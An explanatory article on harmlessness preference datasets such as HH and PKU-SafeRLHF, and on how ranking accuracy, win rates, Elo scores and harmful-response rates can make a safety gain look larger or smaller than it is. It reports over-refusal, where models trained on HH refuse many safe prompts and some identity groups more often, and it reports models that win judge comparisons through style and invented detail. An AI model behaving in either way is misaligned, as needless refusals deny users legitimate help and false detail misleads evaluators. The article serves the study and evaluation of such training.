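# What a percentage gain on a harmlessness preference dataset certifies

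## What is a harmlessness preference dataset, and what is measured on it?

A large language model first learns to produce text by predicting existing text, which does little to keep it from writing abuse or dangerous instructions. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgements of its answers, usually collected as preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response is better on a stated criterion. A harmlessness preference dataset is a collection of these pairs in which the label records which response is less harmful. Researchers use these datasets both to train models and to grade them, and often report the grade as a single percentage.

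Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked car. One response declines and suggests asking the neighbour for the key, and the other describes the tools for the job. A labeller looking for the less harmful response picks the refusal, and the pair enters the dataset with the refusal marked as preferred. If the first response also described the tools, but in less detail, the label would stay the same, because it records only which response is less harmful and not whether either is acceptable.

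### The Helpful and Harmless data

The best-known dataset of this kind comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, together usually called HH. For the harmlessness set, they paid crowdworkers, mostly on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, to attack a model in conversation, which is known as red-teaming. They instructed the workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things.

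At each turn, a worker wrote a message, such as a request for help with a bank robbery, and the interface showed two responses. The worker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from it. The dataset labels the other response as preferred. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons, and the later ones followed the more harmful responses picked in earlier turns. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully trick the model, but they advise anyone who wants to train harmless models to have workers pick the better response instead.

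Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters. An early version of the assistant supplied 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons. Another 2,000 came from a setup that drafted several responses, most often sixteen, and showed the ones a scoring model ranked highest. Anthropic later also collected data from more heavily trained models, but only for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues did not define harm for the workers. They relied on the workers' intuitions, hoping that variety and numbers would make up for lighter checking. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight, so the dataset contains no ties. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) observe that the dataset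 also has no measure of severity, so a pair about a violent crime counts as much as a pair about alphabet soup.

The HH data are old for the field but still heavily used. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and more than 501 public reward models trained on HH. In some newer collections, notably those from Peking University, each pair has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

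### From pairs to a trained model

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer, so that it returns one number for a prompt and a response, higher meaning preferred. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of beating B. A lead of 1 raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible under this formula, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred response beats rejected response).

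The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. This is why Bai and colleagues write that the absolute value of a score has no meaning. Adding a different constant for each prompt changes no prediction either, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The formula also makes an assumption about people's preferences that real judgements need not fit. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy* that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time.

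In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from that of the original model, because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on. The human labels affect the final model only through the reward model, which a developer can replace. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses 75,815 prompts from HH without the original responses or labels, and scores new responses with a different public reward model. A model "trained on HH" may therefore never have learned from HH's judgements of harm.

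Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It works on the language model's own probabilities. For each response in a pair, take the probability that the model now gives it, divide by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and take the logarithm. The difference between the two logarithms, times a constant β, replaces r_A − r_B in the Bradley-Terry formula:

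β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)]

where π stands for the model in training and π_ref for the frozen copy. Minimising the same kind of loss then makes the preferred response likelier relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model has most clearly the wrong way round. The model writes nothing new during this process. It learns from the text already in the pairs.

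### The numbers that go by the name of harmlessness

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of held-out preference pairs (pairs not used in training) that a model orders the same way as the label. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the preferred response higher, and guessing gets half of them right. Accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Tanwar and Atanasova trained small reward models on only the harmlessness half of HH and tested them on XSTest, a collection of requests that are dangerous or merely sound dangerous. Average accuracy was 98.7% where the right response was to refuse and 5.8% where it was to help.

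Researchers can compute a ranking accuracy for the language model itself by checking how often it assigns the higher probability to the preferred response. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found accuracies below 60% on common datasets, including HH, for a range of preference-trained models such as Llama 2 7B Chat. Papers on DPO often compare the ratios from the DPO formula instead, which gives a different figure.

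*Mean reward* or *mean cost* is the average score of the trained model's responses on a set of test prompts. A cost model is a reward model for harm that gives more harmful responses higher scores, so some researchers flip the sign before reporting the mean cost. The "harmlessness" values in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), which run from about 7.4 to 12.2, are negated costs, not percentages.

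*Win rate* is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's response to that of a baseline model, often the same model before preference training. The judge may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to compare the two responses and has its own biases. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In *SHARD* (2026), nearly all the harmlessness comparisons between seven models and their retrained versions were ties, with wins and losses each at 3.1% or less. In an invented case with 3 wins, 1 loss and 96 ties, the win rate is 3% if only outright wins count, 51% if a tie counts as half a win, and 75% if ties are excluded.

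*Harmful-response rate* is the share of a model's responses to a stated set of prompts that are harmful by a stated standard. Many researchers instead report the safety rate, the share that are not harmful. For example, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) uses 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection and a classifier, Llama Guard 3, that labels each response safe or unsafe.

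Ranking accuracy is measured on responses already in the dataset. In HH, those responses come from Anthropic's models of 2022 or earlier, and the accuracy reported is usually that of the reward model, not the model that people will talk to. Mean score, win rate and harmful-response rate, as defined here, are all measured on responses that the trained model writes. Zhang and Ranganath object that ranking accuracy gives weight to pairs of responses the trained model might hardly ever produce.

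Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate moved together early in preference training, then in opposite directions once the model was far from its starting point. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several earlier results in which a reward model's ranking accuracy correlated poorly with the language model's performance after RLHF.

Measures on freshly written responses do not change in proportion to each other either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports both harmlessness win rates and mean costs. A model trained for reward alone won 60.7% of comparisons, with a mean cost of −0.57. Safe RLHF, an established method, reached 76.5% and −2.97. The paper's new method raised the win rate further, to 82.1%, but the mean cost hardly changed, at −3.03.

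The share of responses counted as harmless and the mean reward score can even move in opposite directions. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compared versions of a small model on 50 prompts and counted a response as harmless if its reward score was −3 or higher. One version raised the harmless share from 42% to 44% while its mean score fell from −3.60 to −3.68. Another lowered the share to 36% while its mean score rose to −3.58. Both measures use the same reward model and prompts, but the share changes only when responses cross the −3 threshold.

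### Points, percentages and "8%"

A rise from 50% to 58% is a gain of 8 percentage points, but a relative gain of 16%, because 8 is 16% of the starting value, 50. "Harmlessness improved by 8%" could mean either kind of gain, on any of these measures. The starting values below are invented.

| Reported number | 8 percentage points | 8% relative change | Responses that it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
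| Ranking accuracy | 62% to 70% of held-out pairs in the label's order | 62% to 67% | Those already in the dataset |
| Mean reward score | No such reading, since scores are not percentages | Depends on where the scale has its zero | Those the trained model writes |
| Win rate | 50% to 58% of prompts won | 50% to 54% | Those the trained model writes |
| Harmful-response rate | 20% down to 12% of responses | 20% down to 18.4% | Those the trained model writes |

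In Pant's study, the best version on harmlessness went from 42% to 48%, which the table of improvements lists as +14.29%. That is a gain of 6 percentage points, or three more harmless responses out of fifty. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a much larger gain more carefully. One model's safety rate was 45.2% with ordinary DPO and 82.1% with a modified form, and the paper gives the gain as 36.9 points. It could have reported a bigger number by calling this 82% more safe responses, or a 67% reduction in unsafe responses, which fell from 54.8% to 17.9%.

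A relative change in mean reward score has no fixed size, because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The version of Pant's model that gained 6 points also raised its mean score from −3.60 to −3.52, which is an improvement of about 2% when divided by 3.60. Adding 3.7 to every score would leave all predictions unchanged, but the same improvement would then run from 0.10 to 0.18, a gain of 80%.

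Any reported number is an estimate computed from particular prompts, responses and judgements. The target quantity is the real-world quantity that the authors want to estimate with it, such as how often the model will respond harmfully to its users.

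## What does a win rate say about how often a model does harm?

A win rate compares one model with another, so on its own it cannot show how often either does harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks how to hack into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend emails that trick staff into giving access, and annotators put both in the highest of three severity classes. They still marked one as less harmful, because their guidelines required them to rank even responses at the same level of harm, unless the texts were very similar.

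A model that wrote the preferred response would beat a model that wrote the other, even though both would have helped the hacker. Such pairs are common in this dataset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe.

### Elo scores and win rates

Some researchers report comparisons between models as Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Evaluators compare the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers then look for one score per model that best reproduces all the win rates. A difference between two scores converts back into a win rate:

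P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B)/400))

Here E_A and E_B are the Elo scores of models A and B. Bai and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, so the difference in their version must be the opponent's score minus the model's own. Otherwise, the stronger model would lose most of its comparisons.

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Setting the two equal shows that a lead of 1 in reward-model score corresponds to 400 / ln 10 Elo points, or about 174, the factor that Bai and colleagues give. The conversion is only as accurate as the reward model's predictions of people's choices.

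| Elo lead | Lead in reward-model score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 56 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

Elo scores have no natural zero either, so a percentage change in Elo means nothing.

### The Safe RLHF results

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues report both a comparison and an absolute rate for the same models. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. The third round produced Beaver-v3. Its harmlessness Elo score was 268.31 points above Alpaca-7B's when GPT-4 judged the comparisons and 237.98 points above when people did. By the Elo formula, those leads imply win rates of about 82% and 80%. Dai and colleagues fitted the scores to comparisons among four models, so the observed win rates between these two may have been somewhat different.

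Crowdworkers also labelled individual responses as safe or harmful. On the evaluation prompts, 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses were harmful, against 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

This fall in harm would account for a win rate of about 75% if the comparisons used the same prompts, a safe response always beat a harmful one, the two models' failures were independent, and the judge split all other comparisons evenly. Beaver-v3 would then win on the 51.8% of prompts where only Alpaca-7B's response is harmful (0.5308 × 0.9755) and lose on the 1.1% where only its own is. On the other 47.1%, both responses are safe or both are harmful, and an even split would give Beaver-v3 another 23.5 points.

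The remaining 7 points in GPT-4's figure and 4 points in the human figure must come from pairs in which both responses were safe or both were harmful. That would require GPT-4 to favour Beaver-v3 in about 65% of those pairs, and the human judges to favour it in about 59%. Such a preference is likely for GPT-4 because its instructions were to give a higher score to a response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and they also called for more helpful information in responses that were already safe. GPT-4 was therefore partly judging helpfulness when both responses were safe.

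The same arithmetic works for any two models, if ties count as half a win and a safe response always beats a harmful one:

win rate = 50% + (h_old − h_new)/2 + s × (q − 50%)

Here h_old and h_new are the harmful-response rates of the baseline and the new model, s is the share of prompts on which both responses are safe or both are harmful, and q is the new model's win rate on those prompts. The first two terms give the 75% for Beaver-v3. They don't assume that the models fail independently, because the difference between the harmful-response rates doesn't depend on how the failures overlap. Independence matters only for estimating s.

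Under this formula, even a large fall in harm can produce a modest win rate. Beaver-v3 removed 95% of Alpaca-7B's harmful responses, but even a model that removed all of them would have reached a win rate of only 76.5% from the reduction in harm alone. The second term depends on the difference between the two rates, not their ratio, so a model that goes from 5% harmful responses to none gets the same 52.5% win rate as one that goes from 55% to 50%.

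### Wins without a fall in harm

The third term can produce a high win rate by itself. For example, two hypothetical models might each respond harmfully to 2% of prompts, independently of each other, while a judge prefers the new model's wording in 75% of the pairs where both responses are safe.

| Pair of responses | Share of prompts | New model's wins | Contribution to win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
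| Both safe | 96.04% | 75% | 72.03% |
| Only the baseline's is harmful | 1.96% | 100% | 1.96% |
| Only the new model's is harmful | 1.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Both harmful | 0.04% | 50% | 0.02% |
| Total | 100% | | 74.01% |

The new model wins 74% of comparisons, yet its users encounter exactly as much harm as before. Beaver-v3 won almost the same share, 75%, through a fall in harmful responses from 53% to 2%. If the new model were harmful on 4% of prompts, twice the baseline rate, it would still win about 73%.

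Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent found a real case of this kind, though for overall quality. In *HRLAIF*, they trained a model on preferences that ChatGPT had labelled. Human evaluators then compared the model's responses to 240 prompts with its responses from before this training. They also marked each response as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and helpful. The trained model won 58.13% of comparisons, but the share of satisfactory responses fell from 62.92% before training to 58.33% after. On open questions, the trained model won 85% of comparisons, while the satisfactory share stayed at 95%.

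Li and colleagues read the cases and found that most of the wins came from better style and more detail in answers that were already satisfactory. Some of the added detail was false, which explains the fall in the satisfactory share. They had introduced the second label because they had seen other models gain wins this way without knowing more or reasoning better.

On their roughly 20 safety prompts, the two measures moved in the same direction but by different amounts. The share of satisfactory responses rose from 90% to 95% with the basic method, which is one more response, and to 100% with an improved method, which is two more. Those gains alone would give win rates of 52.5% and 55%, but the evaluators' preferences gave 62.5% and 67.5%. Most of the lead over 50% therefore came from something other than the change in satisfactory responses.

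### Ties and saturation

The rule for counting ties affects comparisons between methods as well as single win rates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reports wins, ties and losses separately, so readers can apply each rule. Its new method and Safe RLHF both started from a small model, Qwen2.5-3b. On harmlessness, against the version without safety training, the new method had 81% wins, 8% ties and 11% losses, while Safe RLHF had 61% wins, 30% ties and 9% losses.

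| How ties count | New method | Safe RLHF | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (wins as a share of all prompts) | 81% | 61% | 20 points |
| As half a win | 85% | 76% | 9 points |
| Excluded (wins as a share of decided prompts) | 88% | 87% | 1 point |

These are all correct, but they answer different questions. The last row shows that when the judge found a difference, it preferred each method to the untrained version about equally often. The first row shows that it found a difference in the new method's favour more often. In a direct comparison, the new method beat Safe RLHF on 49% of prompts and lost on 33%, which supports the view that it is ahead.

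The formula above counts a tie as half a win, so two identical models score 50% against each other. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) states this rule explicitly. If only outright wins counted, two identical models would score 0%, so a win rate below 50% would not necessarily mean that the new model is worse.

Ties become more frequent as models improve. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons in *SHARD* were ties, which the paper treats as evidence that its method left the models' safety unchanged. But two equally harmful answers can also tie, so the tie rate does not show how safe the models were to begin with. *SHARD* also reports tests that score each response by itself.

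When a baseline rarely does harm, a safer model has few chances to win by avoiding harm. If the baseline is harmful on 2% of prompts, a model that never does harm would win on those and, with an even split on the rest, reach only 51%. A higher win rate has to come from preferences between two safe responses or from differences in degree between two harmful ones. Forbidding ties makes this worse because the judge must then pick a winner even when it sees no difference in harm.

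### The choice of baseline

A weak baseline creates the opposite problem, because almost any training produces wins against it. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gives both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts, which makes improvements easier to see. That suits a study of a training method, but it makes the win rate a poor guide to the final model's safety. Judged on harm alone, a model that is harmful on 10% of prompts would win about 72% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on Dai and colleagues' prompts, but 51% against a baseline that is harmful on 12%. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, from December 2025, still includes a win rate against Alpaca-7B, alongside percentages of harmful responses on several sets of prompts.

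A model trained with no safety signal can still beat a weak baseline on harmlessness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, training for helpfulness alone produced the 60.7% harmlessness win rate, which the paper attributes to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in language models. Whatever the reason, a safety method tested in the same way should have to beat 60.7%, not just 50%, before it gets credit for the gain.

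Ji and colleagues compared nine trained models with their starting points, three versions of Alpaca built on successive generations of Meta's Llama models. They trained each version on an older dataset called BeaverTails, on single overall preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF, and on that dataset's separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the harmlessness win rates:

| Starting model | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF, single preference | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
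|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

All nine models beat their starting points, and for Alpaca2 and Alpaca3 the separate labels gave the best results by a clear margin. But Ji and colleagues do not state whether people or a judge model made these comparisons, how many prompts they used, or how they counted ties. They also give no harmful-response rate for any of the three starting models or nine trained ones. They could have estimated these rates with the classifier they introduce in the same paper, which separates safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy.

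Without those rates, the highest win rate, 94.0%, is hard to interpret. If the judge considered only whether each response was safe or harmful, and ties counted as half a win, the trained model's harmful-response rate would have to be 88 percentage points lower than Alpaca2's, so Alpaca2 must have responded harmfully to at least 88% of the prompts. The prompts may have provoked harmful responses that often, or the judge may often have preferred the trained model's response when both were safe or both were harmful.

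Ji and colleagues also compared the BeaverTails models directly with the models trained on separate labels. The results show that win rates against a common weak opponent can be a poor guide to how two trained models fare against each other. Against Alpaca1, the two trained models had similar win rates, 83.7% and 86.5%. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the second model beats the first about 56% of the time, but it won 88.4% of the direct comparisons. For Alpaca3, the formula predicts 79%, and the reported figure is 92.3%. For Alpaca2, the predicted and reported figures are closer, at 90% and 86.5%. The gaps may arise because two trained models often both give safe responses, and the judge then ranks them by features that mattered less when the opponent was often harmful.

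### Mild and severe harms

Each prompt counts once in a win rate, however serious the harm. Suppose a new model stops giving rude replies to 9 prompts out of 100 but starts giving workable instructions for a mass poisoning in reply to another. If the other 90 prompts are ties, each counted as half a win, the new model has a win rate of 54% against the old one, though most people would call it more dangerous.

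A plain harmful-response rate, which falls by 8 percentage points in this example, has the same weakness. Grading severity as well would fix this, and Ji and colleagues' dataset has the labels to do it. Their lowest severity class covers slight discomfort and lawful acts, while their highest covers large-scale casualties and damage that requires a national or international response. Their win rates don't use these classes.

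*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, does measure severity. It compares models trained to refuse dangerous requests with models trained by a new method to help as far as the safety rules allow. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, the older model, as moderate or high severity. For GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, the share was 14.7%. These are shares of the unsafe responses only, so calculating how often severe harm occurs also requires the rate of unsafe responses.

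Severity can also help to interpret a rise in the harmful-response rate. In a controlled experiment, a model with the new training was slightly less safe on malicious requests than an otherwise matched model without it. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less severe. A single win rate on those prompts could not have separated the frequency of failures from their severity.

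### Why researchers use win rates

Win rates do have advantages over labelling each response safe or harmful. An evaluator can say that one response is less harmful than another without deciding where harm begins, which people and organisations disagree about. Comparisons can also capture differences that the labels miss. For example, a poison recipe that omits the quantities is less useful to a poisoner than a complete one, but both would be labelled harmful.

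Yuan and colleagues' human evaluation shows that a fixed safety threshold can hide a change in how severe the harmful responses are. Reviewers rated responses to prompts about illegal behaviour on a four-point scale from unsafe to safe, and the researchers counted the upper two points as safe. In the controlled experiment, the safe share was 87% for the model trained to refuse and 90% for the model with the new training, but the share of responses in the lowest category fell by a third. If a judge compared responses only by whether they were safe or harmful, and ties were split evenly, the 3-point gain would move the win rate only to 51.5%. A judge who also distinguished unsafe from borderline responses could give the better model a larger lead.

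This sensitivity comes from pairs in which both responses fall on the same side of the line. In those pairs, a judge's preference for wording or helpfulness can also be mistaken for a difference in harm. A high win rate is therefore good evidence of a small safety improvement only if the judge's choices in those pairs are based on harm. An absolute rate helps to show how much of the win rate depends on such pairs.

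Yuan and colleagues report both the share of safe responses and win rates, but no win rate for harmlessness alone. For each of 2,000 prompts, three to five people compared responses from o3 and GPT-5 Thinking and rated the safety of each response separately. The share of responses rated safe was 85% for o3 and 90% for GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. Neither figure includes ties, so about 12% of comparisons were ties. Reviewers also chose the response that better balanced safety and helpfulness overall, and they again favoured GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training.

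Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, also use win rates only for helpfulness. For safety they report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. Adding safety material at an intermediate stage of training lowered the average rate from 30.4% to 8.4% in the smallest of three Qwen3 models, from 34.1% to 6.6% in the middle one, and from 25.4% to 4.9% in the largest. The paper also reports these as relative reductions of 72% to 81%. If a judge had compared the responses only on whether each was harmful, the same improvements would have appeared as win rates of about 60% to 64%.

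## What did the people who labelled the data judge?

HH's crowdworkers judged harm without a definition, so a "preferred" label in the harmlessness half means only that one person found the other response worse. Chehbouni and colleagues audited the dataset to find out what the preferred responses contain.

They began with the workers' messages, which a clustering algorithm sorted into ten topics. Nine covered recognisable kinds of trouble, including theft, violence, racist language and harmful pranks. They named the tenth "irrelevant" because it held questions such as what noises dinosaurs made. Such questions are hard to answer harmfully, but a choice between two answers to one still counts as a judgement about harm.

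### What the preferred responses contain

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to draw up categories, then classified a random tenth of the preferred responses, about 4,200. They asked whether the model had refused the harmful request, failed to answer or complied, but they did not question the workers' ideas of harm.

| Category | What the preferred response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
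| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Does no harm because the model fails, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful views, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

In one unhelpful case, a user asked for a list of perverse words and the model returned the placeholder "<one of the words from the list>". In one harmful case, a user wanted to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the preferred response recommended websites for buying a slave.

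These labels only compare two responses, so all of them could be correct, and the audit does not count wrong labels. But a reward model with 100% ranking accuracy on these pairs would give the higher score to a failed or harmful response in about 88% of them.

This matters when a paper presents the accuracy as evidence of harmlessness. It may not matter to a researcher who only wants to compare training algorithms. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the HH paper and found that fewer than half were about safety.

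The audit has its own weakness because one of its authors labelled each response and nobody checked most of the labels. For a random 400 responses, the team added a second label and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50, which, given how common each category was, means the two labels matched for about 70% of the responses. The category totals hardly changed, with 184 unhelpful responses on one reading and 183 on the other, so the overall shares are more reliable than any single label. Readers with a different view of harm could still divide acceptable from harmful responses differently. In one disputed case, the assistant declined to support the Black Lives Matter movement and wished it were less confrontational, which one reader found acceptable and the other found harmful.

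Annotators have also preferred harmful responses in datasets other than HH. In BeaverTails, the annotators also judged whether each response was safe in itself, and they labelled 45% of the preferred responses harmful.

### What models learn from these labels

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on HH. These are small, older models. Newer ones have often had safety training already, which would make the dataset's own effect hard to isolate. They trained three versions of each model: one on only the helpfulness half, one on all of HH, and one on a filtered HH that left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first trained every version to imitate the preferred responses, then applied DPO.

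Each version wrote 25 short responses to every prompt in XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with safe ones. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "i am a computer program".

| Model | Training data | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness half | 0.08% | 0.10% |
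| | All of HH | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| | Filtered HH | 49.18% | 23.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness half | 1.40% | 0.08% |
| | All of HH | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| | Filtered HH | 39.34% | 17.17% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness half | 0.98% | 0.13% |
| | All of HH | 62.54% | 25.95% |
| | Filtered HH | 59.30% | 21.41% |

A paper that reported only refusals of unsafe prompts could claim a gain of 61 percentage points for GPT-2 large. The same model also came to refuse a third of the safe prompts.

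The phrase list also counts responses like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking" as refusals, and the researchers noticed more of these after training on all of HH. After that training, "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 large's outputs, compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on helpfulness. They think this probably comes from the many preferred responses in which the model had failed to understand. The 61.24% therefore includes both refusals of dangerous requests and a learned habit of responding as if the request was unclear. Phrase matching would also count a response that apologises and then complies.

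In a second test, Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into each of 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 large trained on all of HH refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those with "hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". In HH itself, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness half. The researchers conclude that training on HH can teach a model to associate some groups with harm.

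The filtered versions support this, since they refused fewer safe prompts for almost every identity term. Across XSTest as a whole, though, refusals of safe prompts fell in two models and rose slightly in Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell in all three, so part of the improvement may reflect weaker safety training.

### Anthropic's reasons and its own doubts

Bai and colleagues left harm undefined because they wanted to test their training techniques, not to prescribe what "harmless" should mean. They also encountered over-refusal, in models far larger than GPT-2. Earlier in the project, many of their trained models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure.

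They explain that a plain "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score and is easy for a model to learn. A better response would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they call "hostage negotiation". HH has few examples of this because, during data collection, each conversation continued from the more harmful response. After the first turn, models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like.

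This is why Bai and colleagues advise others to have workers choose the better response. But when they tried that design, some workers were confused by having to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response, and often made mistakes. Anyone who follows the advice will need clearer instructions than Bai and colleagues gave.

The researchers also acknowledged that they had checked the labels only lightly. When they chose which workers to keep working with, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on their choices between responses. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two matched about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024)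 compared this with the 72.6% agreement that OpenAI reported among its own labellers.

The 63% comes from about 320 comparisons that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so it is not an agreement rate for harm alone. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

### How many of the labels are wrong?

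Label noise is the share of labels that are wrong by the dataset's own criterion. In HH the criterion is each worker's own sense of harm, so a careless click is an error but an unusual opinion is not. No one has a record of which clicks were careless, so each estimate of noise in HH counts disagreements with some substitute for the correct labels.

The agreement rate gives a first estimate. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups were wrong equally often and independently, they would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

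(1 − e)² + e² = 0.63

This gives an error rate e of about 25%.

Wang and colleagues found a similar figure by a different method. They trained ten reward models on the same HH pairs in different orders and averaged their scores. In about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response had the higher average score, although all ten models had trained on the opposite label. Reversing the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest average margins (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) produced better reward models, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake, and their scores can reflect a majority view of harm over a minority one.

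*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. Cleanlab, a tool that flags items whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions, flagged 38.97% of HH. The paper counts 321,600 items, about twice the number of comparisons in HH, and its method scores one response at a time. The items therefore appear to be single responses, labelled good if a worker preferred them and bad if not, so the figure is not the share of mislabelled pairs.

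When both responses in a pair help with a crime, the one that helps less is correctly labelled as the better of the two. Viewed alone, it looks like a bad response mislabelled as good. The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of SHP, which pairs Reddit replies, but only 1.44% to 6.09% of three datasets that give each response an absolute rating. The HH figure also covers the helpfulness half of the dataset, so it is not an estimate for harmlessness alone.

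Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, went further and produced a cleaned version called CHH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair four times. Its instructions were to make no choice if both were toxic or harmful, and otherwise to give helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight. These are the results for the harmlessness test set:

| Class | Pairs | Share | In the cleaned set? |
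|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 799 | 34.6% | Yes |
| Opposite | 485 | 21.0% | Yes |
| Toxic | 903 | 39.1% | No |
| Vague | 116 | 5.0% | No |
| Empty | 4 | 0.2% | No |

"Same" means GPT-4 chose the originally preferred response at least three times out of four. The paper defines "opposite" in the same words, evidently by mistake. The intended meaning must be that GPT-4 chose the rejected response at least three times. Liu and colleagues describe both classes as correctly labelled, which makes sense for the "opposite" class only if they reversed the original labels.

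The cleaning removed 1,023 of the 2,307 pairs (44%), but only 4% of the corresponding helpfulness test set. Nearly all the difference comes from the "toxic" class, in which even the preferred response is toxic. This class makes up 39% of the pairs, close to the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues classified as harmful, although one team used GPT-4 and the other read the responses themselves. Both figures measure how often the choices on offer were poor, not how often the labels were wrong.

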